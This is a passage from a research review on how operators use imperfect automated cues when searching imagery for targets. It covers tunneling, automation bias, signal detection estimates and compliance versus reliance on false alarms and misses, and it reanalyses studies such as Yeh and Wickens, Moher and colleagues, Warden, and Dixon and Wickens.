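Yeh and Wickens next made some of the cues wrong, in *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001). Sixteen military personnel piloted a simulated unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets in terrain shown at two levels of realism. Some targets had cues, which were either 100% or 75% reliable. Reliability here is best read as predictive value.

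Cues again helped people find the targets they expected and drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects shrank when the cues were less reliable. *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000) and *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) report the same results. The conference paper also had 16 military participants and the same two reliability levels, and it shares whole sentences with the dissertation. The three publications probably draw on largely the same data, so they should not count as three independent replications.

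In the search model from the first section, cues must save less time when some of them are wrong. With 32 objects, a correct cue cuts the average search from 9.2 seconds to 4.9. If one cue in four is wrong, and the searcher rejects it and then searches normally, those trials take about 9.5 seconds. The average with cues is then about 6 seconds, so the saving falls from 4.3 seconds to a little over 3. It will fall further if she learns to doubt the cues and takes longer to confirm the correct ones.

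Wrong cues reduce tunneling too, because a searcher who finds nothing at the cued place has to look elsewhere and may come across the unexpected target. At the 1998 detection rates, people who searched as though they had no cue on a quarter of the trials would find 0.75 × 53 + 0.25 × 72, or about 58% of the devices, against 53% with perfect cues. Any larger improvement would mean that people also searched more widely when the cue was right. This has some support in basic research by Greenwood and Parasuraman, cited by Warden, in which less reliable cues went with a wider focus of attention.

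None of this is an argument for a worse detector. The operator searches more widely with poor cues because they save her less work.

According to *Display signaling in augmented reality*, people found the more realistic images compelling and depended more on the cues in them when the cues were reliable. But Yeh and Wickens found that realism had no direct influence on trust in the display, and Yeh attributes its effects to visibility, since targets were harder to see in the more detailed scenes.

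Visibility is the better explanation because it accounts for a change in behaviour without a change in attitude. Operators who can barely see the targets have less evidence of their own, so it makes sense for them to depend on a reliable cue, even if their opinion of the machine has not improved. This suggests that experiments with simple, clean images may underestimate how much people will depend on cues in real terrain.

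Half of the participants in the 2000 experiment flew the route themselves while the other half watched someone else's flight path. Flying also had no direct effect on trust, but it changed how people performed when the cues were unreliable, which Yeh attributes to the extra mental effort. This fits the pooled studies in the previous section, where imperfect aids harmed only people who were also flying.

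### Capture, quitting or surprise

People might miss an uncued target because a bright mark captures their attention, because they stop searching after dealing with the marked object, or because they do not expect anything else. These explanations predict different results, and newer experiments have begun to distinguish between them.

In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) had people look for a T among L's. Each image held 12 faint, randomly rotated letters under visual noise that imitates breast tissue in a mammogram. A third of the images contained a T. The analysis covered 163 people, nearly all of whom took part online.

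One group saw no cues. In the other two groups, a red circle sometimes surrounded one of the letters. When an image contained a T, the circle was on the T 75% of the time for the "high-predictive" group and 25% of the time for the "low-predictive" group, and otherwise on an L. In both groups, half of the images without a T also had a circle, always on an L. The 75% and 25% are therefore hit rates. The predictive values, meaning the share of circles that marked a T, were 37.5% and 12.5%. Nobody told the participants how accurate the circles were.

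| Group | T found, circle on it | T found, circle on an L | T found overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No circles | – | – | 63% |
| Hit rate 25% | 84% | 62% | 67% |
| Hit rate 75% | 89% | 42% | 78% |

Accurate circles helped people more overall than inaccurate ones, but they also made people miss more of the T's that were not circled. People who saw accurate circles missed 58% of these T's, compared with 37% for people who had no circles. Inaccurate circles did not have this effect.

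Attention capture alone does not easily explain this result, because both groups saw the same red circle. Capture should also have slowed people who found the T elsewhere, because they would have looked at the wrong letter first. They took 3.4 and 3.6 seconds in the two groups with circles and 3.3 seconds without circles, and the differences were not significant.

Capture may still play some part. In an earlier experiment, Moher (2021) found that a conspicuous object made people stop searching early even though it was never the target and was irrelevant to the task. Moher and colleagues also cite work by Kunar and Watson in which people told to ignore the marks entirely made fewer errors but still relied on them to some extent.

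The evidence for early quitting is stronger. When an image had a circle but no T, people in the 75% group gave up after 3.3 seconds, compared with 4.4 seconds for people who had no circles and 4.5 for the 25% group. They also gave up sooner on images with no circle, after 3.5 seconds compared with 4.4. So about 70% of the time they saved came from a general habit of searching less, whether or not a circle was present, and the rest came from seeing a circle. In this report's terms, quitting early on an unmarked image is reliance, because the person acts as if the lack of a mark shows there is no target.

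It also made some sense to quit early. The design implies that when the circled letter was an L, there was a T elsewhere in 20% of images in the 75% group and 43% in the 25% group. (Moher and colleagues give 12.5% and 37.5%, which are shares of all the images with a circle.) With no circles, the chance of a T was 33%. People in the 75% group therefore had the least reason to keep looking after finding a circled L. They were roughly aware of this, putting the chance of a T elsewhere at 23% on average, compared with 37% in the 25% group.

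This makes the strict definition of tunneling hard to apply. If time is short, spending less of it on an image that probably contains nothing more is close to optimal. But the instructions did not emphasize speed, and Moher and colleagues point out that people could have searched the rest of the image and lost little but time. A drone operator would usually rather spend an extra second searching than miss a missile launcher.

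Surprise cannot explain these misses, because people were looking for the T on every trial. It also cannot explain the 19-point gap in the nuclear device experiment, where the device was just as rare near a soldier as near a tank. Without a cue, people found 98% of ordinary targets and 72% of devices, and surprise probably explains some of that difference. But the comparison is confounded, because people who reported the soldier first could not then report the device.

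Nicoll (2024), in *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, a Flinders University thesis, suggests that cues interfere more with detecting uncued targets when those targets are surprising. Participants played a video game in which they monitored a scene and clicked on any threat. Frequent threats sometimes had cues, but a rare threat never did, and Nicoll measured how often people missed it.

In the first experiment, the rare threat appeared repeatedly, and each person played both with and without cues. The cues were always informative and improved performance on the frequent threats. People did worse on uncued threats when they had cues, but this was only a trend. In the second experiment, the rare threat appeared once per person, and different people played with and without cues. More people missed it when they had cues, whether or not the cues were informative.

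The contrast suggests that cues most impair detection of targets that people have not encountered before, although the two experiments also differed in whether the same people played in every condition. A third experiment repeated the second in virtual reality. Informative cues again led people to miss the rare threat, but the results with uninformative cues were closer to those with no cues.

Nicoll concludes that relevant cues draw attention, while irrelevant ones act as clutter, which matters in some searches but not others. His results broadly agree with those of Moher and colleagues. In both studies, the cues that reliably caused misses were the relevant ones.

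In a 2012 eye-tracking experiment by Drew and colleagues, which Moher and colleagues review, people looked at less of the image when it contained computer marks, and they missed more targets elsewhere when a mark was on a non-target. Hulleman, Li and Wolfe (2025) tracked the eyes of 20 people searching for a T among L's, and their title states their conclusion: *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing*. If they are right, a box helps the operator only by drawing her eyes to the truck, not by helping her see it better. Looking at the box also leaves her less time to look at the rest of the scene.

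The evidence favours a learned habit as the main reason operators miss unmarked targets. They learn that the marks are usually right, so they search the unmarked parts of the scene less. In some displays, bright marks also seem to contribute a little by capturing attention, and surprise adds more when the unmarked target is new to the operator.

### How large the cost is

The three experiments in Warden's dissertation give the best reason to doubt that cues always make people miss many more unmarked targets. People searched for a routine target, which might have a cue, and for a less expected, high-priority target, which never did. They searched on a wide desktop display, in a see-through headset, and while moving through a virtual scene.

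Cues greatly improved the speed and accuracy of the search for routine targets in all three settings. People made more errors on the high-priority target when the routine one had a cue, but the difference was not significant in any of the experiments. The effect was still small and not significant when Warden pooled the data from 119 people (p = 0.14, with an effect size of 0.12 standard deviations). Showing two cues at once, such as an arrow for the general direction and a highlight on the target itself, did not make the effect worse.

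Warden notes that the high-priority target appeared on few trials, so her experiments had little power to detect tunneling and do not establish that there was none. However, the confidence interval for the extra errors runs from about −1 to +10 percentage points, so the pooled data do not fit an effect as large as the 19 points that Yeh and colleagues found, or the 21 that Moher and colleagues found with accurate cues.

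The experiments also differ in ways that could explain this. Moher and colleagues' unmarked T was faint and easy to overlook on a quick search. Yeh and colleagues' trials ended with the first report, which probably widened the gap they found. Repetition may have helped Warden's participants, as it seems to have helped those in Nicoll's first experiment, but people kept missing the nuclear device even though it also appeared repeatedly. A fair reading of this evidence is a drop in detection of unmarked targets of between zero and 20 points, and anyone planning to use the software should measure it with their own operators and imagery.

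### How many targets the software must mark

Whether cues are worth the cost depends on how many of the targets the software marks. Take some invented figures. Operators working without the software find 70% of all targets. With it, they find 95% of the targets it marks, but only 50% of those it leaves unmarked. If m is the share of targets that the software marks, the percentage they find with it is

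95m + 50(1 − m)

This is more than 70 only when m is greater than 20/45, or about 44%.

| Share of targets marked | Targets found with the software | Targets found without it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59% | 70% |
| 44% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 77% | 70% |
| 80% | 86% | 70% |

If a cue raises detection of a marked target by G percentage points and lowers detection of an unmarked one by L points, the software increases the average number of targets found when the share of targets it marks, m, is greater than L/(G + L). This calculation leaves out the time that good cues save and the harm that false cues do.

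Moher and colleagues' results happen to be close to the invented figures. In the group with accurate circles, a circle on the T raised detection by 26 points, and a circle elsewhere lowered it by 21. At those rates, circles help overall if they mark more than 21/47, or 45%, of the T's. They marked 75%, and people detected 78% of the T's with circles, against 63% without.

In the other group, G was 21 points and L was one point, so the break-even share was about 5%. A buyer therefore can't measure L once and apply it to every version of the software. As the detector improves, operators search the rest of the scene less and become more likely to miss each target it fails to mark. The overall result can still improve, as it did here, because the detector leaves fewer targets unmarked.

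The share of targets marked can also be lower than the hit rate a manufacturer would quote. A detector that finds 90% of trucks marks only 45% of an operator's targets if trucks are half of what she should report. With the invented figures, she would gain almost nothing from it. Raising its hit rate on trucks to 99% would bring the share only to 49.5%, so training it on a second type of vehicle could help her more.

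The example also assumes that marked and unmarked targets are equally hard to find. In practice, a truck under a camouflage net is hard for both the detector and the operator to find, and Moher and colleagues warn that cues may fail most often on the images that people find difficult. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the detector marks the easy targets, and that the operator would have found 80% of these without help. The cues then raise her detection rate on them by only 15 points. If she still loses 20 points on the hard, unmarked ones, the software has to mark 57% of all targets for her to find as many as she would without cues.

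Finally, some targets matter more than others. If missing an unmarked missile launcher is three times as bad as missing a marked truck, the break-even share under the original figures rises from 44% to 71%. Yeh and colleagues' experiment is an extreme case, because participants found 98% of the ordinary targets with or without a cue. The cues could hardly raise detection of those targets and could only lower detection of the device, so the only reason to use them was the time they saved.

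## Accepting false cues

Sometimes the software boxes a hay bale, and the operator reports it as a truck. Researchers usually attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to follow the machine's output without adequately checking the raw image. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, use the term more broadly, for any tendency to depend too much on an automated system, and apply it to accidents with cars, airliners and air defences. The broader meaning includes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, whereas accepting a false cue is an error of commission.

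The definition includes a cause, poor checking, but most experiments record only the result. An operator who reports a boxed bale as a target may have checked it badly, or checked it well and still got it wrong.

### Three reasons to report a hay bale

The operator may not have checked at all. She saw the box, took it for a truck and reported it.

She may have looked carefully but let the box influence her judgment. Expecting a truck, she may have mistaken a shadow on the bale for a wheel, or stopped looking after she found one truck-like feature.

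Or she may have looked carefully, found the image unclear, and sensibly deferred to software that is usually right. In that case she used the cue as evidence and it happened to be wrong, which isn't a bias.

Signal detection theory gives the error rate to expect from someone who defers sensibly. Let V be the predictive value of the cues and d′ the operator's own sensitivity when she inspects a cued object. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she makes the fewest errors with the criterion

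c = −ln[V/(1 − V)] / d′

If the cue's predictive value is 85% and the observer's d′ is 1.5, her optimal criterion c is −1.16. She then accepts 97% of the true cues and 66% of the false ones, although she has checked every one. In a clearer image, where her d′ is 3, she should accept only 18% of the false cues. So an experimenter who finds that people accept two-thirds of false cues can't conclude that they are biased without knowing how well they could see.

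How many false cues an operator should accept also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If reporting a bale as a truck is ten times as bad as rejecting a real truck, the operator with a d′ of 1.5 should accept only 13% of false cues, even though this means rejecting about a third of the true ones.

Eye movements and response times could help separate these explanations. Eye movements show whether the operator looked at the boxed object and for how long, though people can look straight at something without taking it in. Response times help because an operator who doesn't check should accept a false cue as quickly as a true one, while one who does check should slow down when the object fits the target poorly.

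The third kind is her sensitivity and criterion for cued objects. If she never checks, she accepts true and false cues equally often, and her d′ is zero. If she defers sensibly, her d′ is the same as without the software and her criterion moves by the amount in the formula. If the box biases her judgment, her criterion moves further or her d′ falls. But an operator who skips the check on half the trials and does it well on the rest can have the same average d′ as one who always checks poorly. The spread of her response times would then be more informative than their average, because skipped checks should form a separate group of fast answers.

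### When the most helpful cue is wrong

In their 2023 experiment, Warden and colleagues tested what people do when a headset's cue is wrong. Fifty-six psychology students each studied a picture of an object made of toy blocks for five seconds, then looked for it among 48 such objects spread around a room. They searched with no cue and with the same kinds of arrow, map and picture cues as in the group's 2022 experiment.

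For half of the students, the cues were always right. The other 28 knew that the cues might be wrong, and they were wrong on two of the 12 trials with each kind of cue (17%). On those trials, the experimenters had replaced the object with a lookalike that differed in two respects, such as a colour and a shape, and the arrow or map directed the student to it. The correct response was to select a plain blue block, which meant "not present".

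The arrow was the best cue when it was correct. It saved about ten seconds compared with an unaided search, and the map was only two or three seconds slower than the arrow. The picture improved accuracy, but it was about 15 seconds slower than the arrow and slower than no cue. When the cues were wrong, the order of accuracy reversed.

| Cue | Correct, cue right | Correct, cue wrong | Time to accept a wrong cue | Time to reject it |
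|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% | 13% | 11.3 s | 41.0 s |
| Map | lower than arrow | close to arrow | 15.0 s | 38.3 s |
| Picture | 80% | 43% | 37.6 s | 52.1 s |

Without a cue, people were right about 65% of the time.

Warden and colleagues suggest that the arrow is compelling because it appears to be part of the real scene, and that people are more likely to follow a more compelling cue blindly. This explanation does not easily account for the map. It was fixed to the screen and took longer to use, yet people followed an incorrect map about as often as an incorrect arrow.

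The difference probably has more to do with how each cue changes the task. The arrow and the map lead to a single object, so the student can finish without comparing anything. If she does compare, she has to rely on a memory about ten seconds old. With the picture, she has to compare to find the object, so she has already checked it by the time she selects it.

The picture condition also differs from the other two because the picture stayed accurate. A wrong arrow pointed at the lookalike, but a "wrong" picture still showed the object the student had studied, and only the object in the room had changed. Students who chose the lookalike were therefore mistaking one object for another rather than accepting a false cue. Students shown a "wrong" picture gave a wrong answer 57% of the time.

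That figure is a rough baseline for honest confusion, and the arrow's error rate of 87% is 30 points above it. Warden and colleagues instead use the error rate without a cue, about 30%, and conclude that automation bias caused about half of the errors with the picture and most of those with the arrow and map. But searching unaided for an object that is usually in the room is a different task from noticing that a near copy has replaced it. With the picture's error rate as the baseline, automation bias would account for fewer errors, though still a substantial number.

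If every error with a wrong arrow was a choice of the lookalike and every error with a correct arrow was a rejection of the target, people accepted 89% of the correct arrows and 87% of the wrong ones. That gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.1, which means they could hardly tell the two apart. People who didn't check the arrows would produce figures like these, but so would people who checked them against a poor memory.

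The response times suggest that people didn't check. Warden and colleagues report that students who accepted a wrong arrow did so about as quickly as students whose arrows were always right. The time to reject an arrow is weaker evidence, because a sensible person searches the rest of the room before reporting that an object is missing. At the estimated 0.4 seconds per object, inspecting the other 47 takes 19 seconds, which is nearly two-thirds of the time difference between accepting and rejecting. There were also only 56 trials with a wrong arrow, and people rejected about seven of them. The time spent looking at the cued object would be a better test, and the headset already registered which object a student was looking at.

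Despite all this, the students were right more often with the arrow than with the picture, 76% against 74% over all 12 trials. Following the arrow every time would have given 83%. The experimenters asked for speed and accuracy and attached no special penalty to choosing a lookalike, so the students would have done better in this experiment by checking less.

A soldier would normally consider a false identification worse than a missed one. In every 100 trials, the arrow led to about 14.5 errors on wrong cues and 9 on correct ones, compared with 9.5 and 16.7 for the picture. If errors on wrong cues are more than one and a half times as bad as errors on correct cues, the picture is the better cue, provided the soldier has the extra 15 seconds.

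### On the helmet or in the hand

Soldiers can also get cues from a handheld screen, but they must then match what it shows to the ground in front of them. *Head Up versus Head Down* (Yeh, Merlo and colleagues, 2003) compared a handheld screen with a helmet-mounted display in two experiments. People searched for targets hidden in terrain while also monitoring the display. The cues varied in how precisely they pointed to the target.

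When the helmet display showed little besides the cue, people did better with it than with the hand-held display on cued targets, however imprecise the cue. Not having to look down at a screen and up again helped them more than having symbols in front of the scene hurt them. The helmet display gave no benefit for uncued targets. When it also showed information irrelevant to the task, people detected targets less well than with the hand-held display, and the loss grew with the amount of data they had to inspect.

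The evidence on false cues comes from a summary by Warden and colleagues of an experiment in which soldiers used cues that were 85% reliable. An arrow on the helmet helped them more than a hand-held display when it was right, and did more harm when it pointed at a non-target. Warden and colleagues cite Yeh and Wickens's 2001 paper for this, but the comparison of helmet and hand-held displays matches the 2003 experiments, which they credit with a similar finding elsewhere in the article.

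This resembles the contrast between the arrow and the picture, and the same explanation may apply. A soldier who reads a position from a hand-held screen has to find the matching spot on the ground, and may notice that nothing there looks like a target. With an arrow in his view, he can skip this step.

An imprecise cue also makes it hard for a soldier to skip checking. A mark that is 10° off may have nothing under it, so he must look around for whatever it refers to. A precise false cue sits on a plausible object, so it doesn't prompt him to look further. *Head-Up vs. Head-Down* (Yeh, Wickens and colleagues, 2001), an earlier account of this work, reports that cues improved detection overall and lost a little of their value only when they were more than 7.5° off. People given less precise cues trusted them less and, on trials after the automation had unexpectedly failed, spread their attention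 more widely. Imprecision adds a few seconds to each search, but it may therefore also make a soldier readier for a cue that is completely wrong.

### A machine that answers first

A cue that appears with the object leaves no time to form an independent opinion. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, tested whether delaying the cue helps. Seventeen people in virtual reality headsets watched the ground from a drone flying in near darkness. As each object came into view, a reticle appeared on it, and they had 2.5 seconds to press a button for "target" or "non-target". The reticle turned red if the machine classed the object as a target and blue if it did not. Participants knew that the machine could be wrong.

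One version of the machine gave its judgement instantly and was right 78% of the time, counting both red and blue judgements. The other was right 90% of the time but took between 0.9 and 1.6 seconds.

| | Instant, 78% correct | Delayed, 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| People correct when the machine was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| People correct when the machine was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| People correct overall (calculated) | 79% | 87% |

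Baker and colleagues describe the response to the instant machine as "blind compliance", and think people hesitated over the delayed one because they had already formed their own view. But people were right half the time when the instant machine was wrong, and blind compliance would have made them wrong every time. If people copied the machine without looking on some trials, and ignored it and judged for themselves on the rest, the accuracy figures imply that they copied the instant machine on 37% of trials and the delayed one on 29%, a difference of only eight percentage points.

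The figures also fit a model in which people checked every time and leaned towards the machine's answer. If so, they leaned too little. People agreed with the instant machine on 87% of its correct judgements and about 50% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.1 for telling correct judgements from wrong ones. By the formula for sensible deference, someone with that sensitivity makes the fewest errors by accepting about 71% of this machine's wrong judgements. For the delayed machine, the best rate is about 73%, but people accepted only 39% of its wrong judgements. Always agreeing with the delayed machine would have made them 90% correct, three percentage points better than they managed. These estimates treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad and ignore trials in which people failed to answer in time.

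There is some evidence that people saw more than their answers showed. On trials in which the instant machine was wrong, a program trained to classify targets from people's brain activity, recorded with electrode caps, was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 50.2% for the people themselves. If that result holds up, the colour of the reticle swayed people who had registered the object. However, the program searched for the part of the session and the response-time limit at which each person's signals were easiest to classify, which would inflate its score unless the search used separate data.

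The experiment can't show that the delay made the difference, because the slower machine was also more accurate. The delay may also have limited the machine's influence because some people pressed the button before they saw the colour. The reticle turned white after two seconds to warn that time was running out, so if that timing was the same for both machines, the delayed colour was visible for only 0.4 to 1.1 seconds. The paper also describes the six blocks of trials inconsistently, as three with each machine in one place and as three at each of two workload levels in another.

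Baker and colleagues also combined the recorded answers into simulated groups to see whether people would catch each other's errors. When the machine was wrong, groups of eight were right 74% of the time with the instant version and 100% with the delayed one. They explain that the instant machine led everyone into the same errors, which a group cannot cancel out. The worry is reasonable, since a second analyst who sees the same false cue is not an independent check. But independence alone would not explain the perfect score, because eight independent people who are each right 61% of the time would reach the right answer by simple majority in only about 73% of cases. The score must partly come from the way the simulation weighted answers by response time, or from the particular trials, and all the simulated groups draw on the same 17 people.

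### Changing an answer on a machine's advice

Asking people for their own judgement before they see the machine's shows more directly whether the machine's judgement changes their minds. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) did this in a survey of about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

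People had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds for each. They then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. A control condition had no recommendation. The experimenters chose at random whether the recommendation was right, with equal numbers of right and wrong conditions.

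People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. Horowitz and Kahn then estimated how often people with different levels of background in AI changed their answer on an AI's advice.

| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (hearing or reading about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
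| Experience (programming, using AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn compare trust in AI to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject are overconfident about it. On their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know a lot judge it about right.

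The initial rise is better supported than the later fall. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly, so the 16% for the highest level of knowledge describes very few people. The estimates also come from an equation with a squared term, which tends to produce a hump-shaped curve from any data that rise and then flatten. The unadjusted rates also rise to about the average level of background, then decline and level off, but the equations explain only around 1% of the variation in people's choices.

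Half of the advice was right, so changing an answer is also not the same as automation bias. A better sign of good judgement is changing wrong answers and keeping right ones. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more background in AI did this better, and the share of their changes that were correct rose from around 50% to nearly 70%.

The task was hard for most people. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing would give 2.5. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice from a system that has supposedly been tested extensively. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers on the AI's advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. Much of the switching may therefore have been sensible deference by people with little evidence of their own. It didn't help them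 because the advice was no better than guessing, which they had no way of knowing.

### Rare errors from a reliable machine

Researchers often warn that a more reliable machine makes its remaining errors more dangerous, because people stop checking. Warden and colleagues call it "somewhat ironic" that failures become more likely as automation improves, though they cite one study that disagrees. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, draw a similar conclusion from a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. That finding concerns how steady an aid's accuracy is, rather than how high. An aid with good and bad periods may keep people alert even if its average accuracy is fairly high, because it is unpredictable.

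Whether the warning is true depends on which rounds are counted. Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. On the easier images, the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of all rounds with AI advice, and the cadets did so in 3.9%. But only about half of the advice was wrong, and in the rounds with wrong advice the estimates are 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

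Even these figures include people whose first answer was already wrong, so they had no right answer to abandon. During practice, the public were right 52% of the time and the cadets 77%. If they did about as well on the easier images, the public abandoned a right answer on wrong advice about 35% of the time, and the cadets about 11%. The public's error rate can therefore be given as 9%, 18% or 35%, depending on which cases are counted.

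The distinction matters even more when machines differ in reliability. Let A be the share of false cues that people accept. The number of accepted false cues in every 100 cues is

100 × (1 − V) × A

As the predictive value V rises, A may rise too while the total falls. An operator with a d′ of 1.5 who always checks and defers exactly as much as the formula recommends would produce these results:

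| Predictive value | Share of false cues accepted | False cues accepted per 100 cues | True cues rejected per 100 cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 43% | 12.8 | 6.6 |
| 85% | 66% | 9.9 | 2.4 |
| 95% | 89% | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| 99% | 99% | 1.0 | under 0.1 |

Each false cue becomes harder to catch as the software improves, even for an unbiased operator. She accepts nearly every false cue from the best detector because it is almost always right and she can't see well enough to contradict it. However, she accepts far fewer false cues in total than she would with a worse detector.

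A better detector raises the total number of false cues people accept only if their acceptance rate grows by a larger factor than the share of false cues shrinks. If the detector halves that share, people must accept false cues more than twice as often for the total to rise, which is impossible if they already accepted more than half. The students with the arrow chose wrongly on 87% of the trials with a wrong cue, or about 14.5 such errors per 100 trials. An arrow that was wrong fewer than 14 times in 100 would have led to fewer of these errors even if the students had always followed it.

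The drone experiment supports the same conclusion. In every 100 judgements, the instant machine was wrong 22 times and people accepted 11 of these errors. The delayed machine was wrong ten times and people accepted about four. Even if they had accepted all ten, that would have been fewer than the 11 from the instant machine. People also accepted a smaller share of the more reliable machine's errors, which is the opposite of the warning, although the delay may explain that.

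The total number of false cues accepted can still rise if a reliable machine leads an army to process many more cues. Kahn and colleagues cite an American unit that used the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's software for finding and managing targets. With it, 20 people matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The operator in the table would accept about ten false cues out of 100 from software with a predictive value of 85%. If the software improved to 99% and her unit then gave her 1,000 cues in the same period, she would again accept about ten and would be very unlikely to notice that any were false.

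## False alarms, misses and two kinds of dependence

*Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes two ways of depending on a warning, such as a cockpit alert for ice in the carburettor. The distinction applies just as well to target cues. Compliance means acting as if a target is there when the machine gives a cue, and reliance means acting as if no target is there when it gives none. An operator who reports every boxed truck and still searches the rest of the frame complies with the cues but does not rely on their absence.

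### What each response should depend on

How far an operator should comply depends on the predictive value of the cues. How far she should rely on silence depends on the share of unmarked places that really are empty, which statisticians call the negative predictive value:

(1 − p)(1 − F) / [(1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − H)]

False alarms mainly lower the predictive value of the cues, and misses mainly lower the predictive value of the aid's silence. So if people respond sensibly, false alarms should weaken compliance with cues, and misses should weaken reliance on silence.

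Suppose the drone operator reviews 100 frames of the valley, half of which contain a truck. She has one of two aids, each of which is right on 80 frames.

| Aid | Trucks cued | Empty frames cued | Trucks unmarked | Empty frames unmarked | Predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to false alarms | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 71% | 100% |
| Prone to misses | 30 | 0 | 20 | 50 | 100% | 71% |

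As with the two 85% reliable aids compared earlier, she should check the boxes from the first aid and search the frames that the second leaves unmarked. She may tire of seeing hay bales boxed by the first aid and start to respond to its boxes slowly or ignore them, which researchers call the cry wolf effect. If she is also flying the drone, her flying will probably suffer with the second aid.

The aids make the same number of errors but leave her with different amounts of work. If each frame holds 32 other objects and each object takes 0.29 seconds to inspect, checking 70 boxes takes about 20 seconds, while searching 70 unmarked frames takes more than nine minutes. False alarms should therefore hurt her performance far less than misses, provided each cue marks an exact place and she knows that the aid misses nothing. Several well-known experiments found the opposite.

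### Where pilots looked

Some of the main tests used alerts about an aircraft's instruments instead of target cues. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots flying a simulated drone. The pilots inspected assigned targets, looked for small camouflaged ones along the way, and watched gauges for system failures.

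One group of pilots had no help with the gauges. A second group heard an alert that was always right. For each of the other two groups, the alerts made four errors over a session with ten failures. One group got three false alarms and one miss, and the other got three misses and one false alarm. The pilots in these two groups knew which kind of error to expect.

| | No alerts | Always right | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
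|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Time spent looking at the camera image | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Delay before looking at the gauges, when busy | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Failures detected, when busy | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

Pilots whose alerts missed failures kept going back to the gauges and spent less time on the camera image. Pilots whose alerts were often false were slow to look when one sounded. Once they had looked, they took about 7.5 seconds longer to respond than pilots with perfect alerts, presumably because they were checking the alert. Meyer's distinction predicts both results.

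The results for pilots with false alarms fit less well. Their alerts missed only one failure in ten, yet they spent twice as long on the gauges as pilots with perfect alerts. Wickens and colleagues suggest that the false alarms had made these pilots suspicious of the whole system, even when it gave no alert. But each group had only about ten pilots, and each pilot encountered only a few errors.

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, report two similar experiments without eye tracking. Misses reduced only reliance, while false alarms seemed to reduce both reliance and compliance. The false-alarm result is not firm because the measures of the pilots' other tasks were too insensitive.

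### Two aids with the same information

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, ran a more sensitive test, which a journal published the following year. Thirty-two students used a joystick to hold a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was hard to read. They pressed a key if the gauge's value left a permitted range. The value left that range in half of the 80 trials.

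A quarter of the students had no aid and a quarter had a perfect one. Each of the rest had one of the two 60% correct aids from the pooled studies on the break-even point. Both gave their alerts in a synthesized voice. One caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, and the other caught only eight failures but gave no false alarms.

The aid prone to false alarms sounded in 72 trials, and there was a failure in 56% of them. It was silent in the other eight, none of which had a failure. The miss-prone aid sounded in only eight trials, always correctly, and there was no failure in 56% of the 72 trials when it was silent. With either aid, a student could be certain in eight trials and had hardly any help in the rest, so someone who used the information perfectly would have done equally well with both.

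| | No aid | Perfect aid | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) for failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time, failures with a true alert | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

Only the aid prone to false alarms was significantly worse than no aid. Misses did not affect compliance, since students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alerts as quickly as students with the perfect one.

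To measure reliance, Dixon and colleagues looked at joystick errors in the seconds before any alert or failure, when a student who trusted the aid's silence could ignore the gauge. The average error was 243 for students whose aid gave false alarms and 182 for those whose aid missed failures, not a significant difference. The other two groups averaged 98 and 131. The report gives the 98 to the students without an aid but describes the perfect aid as tending to help, so the two figures are probably swapped. Students whose aid gave false alarms did significantly worse than those with the perfect aid, even in trials where the aid stayed silent throughout. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms damage reliance as well as compliance.

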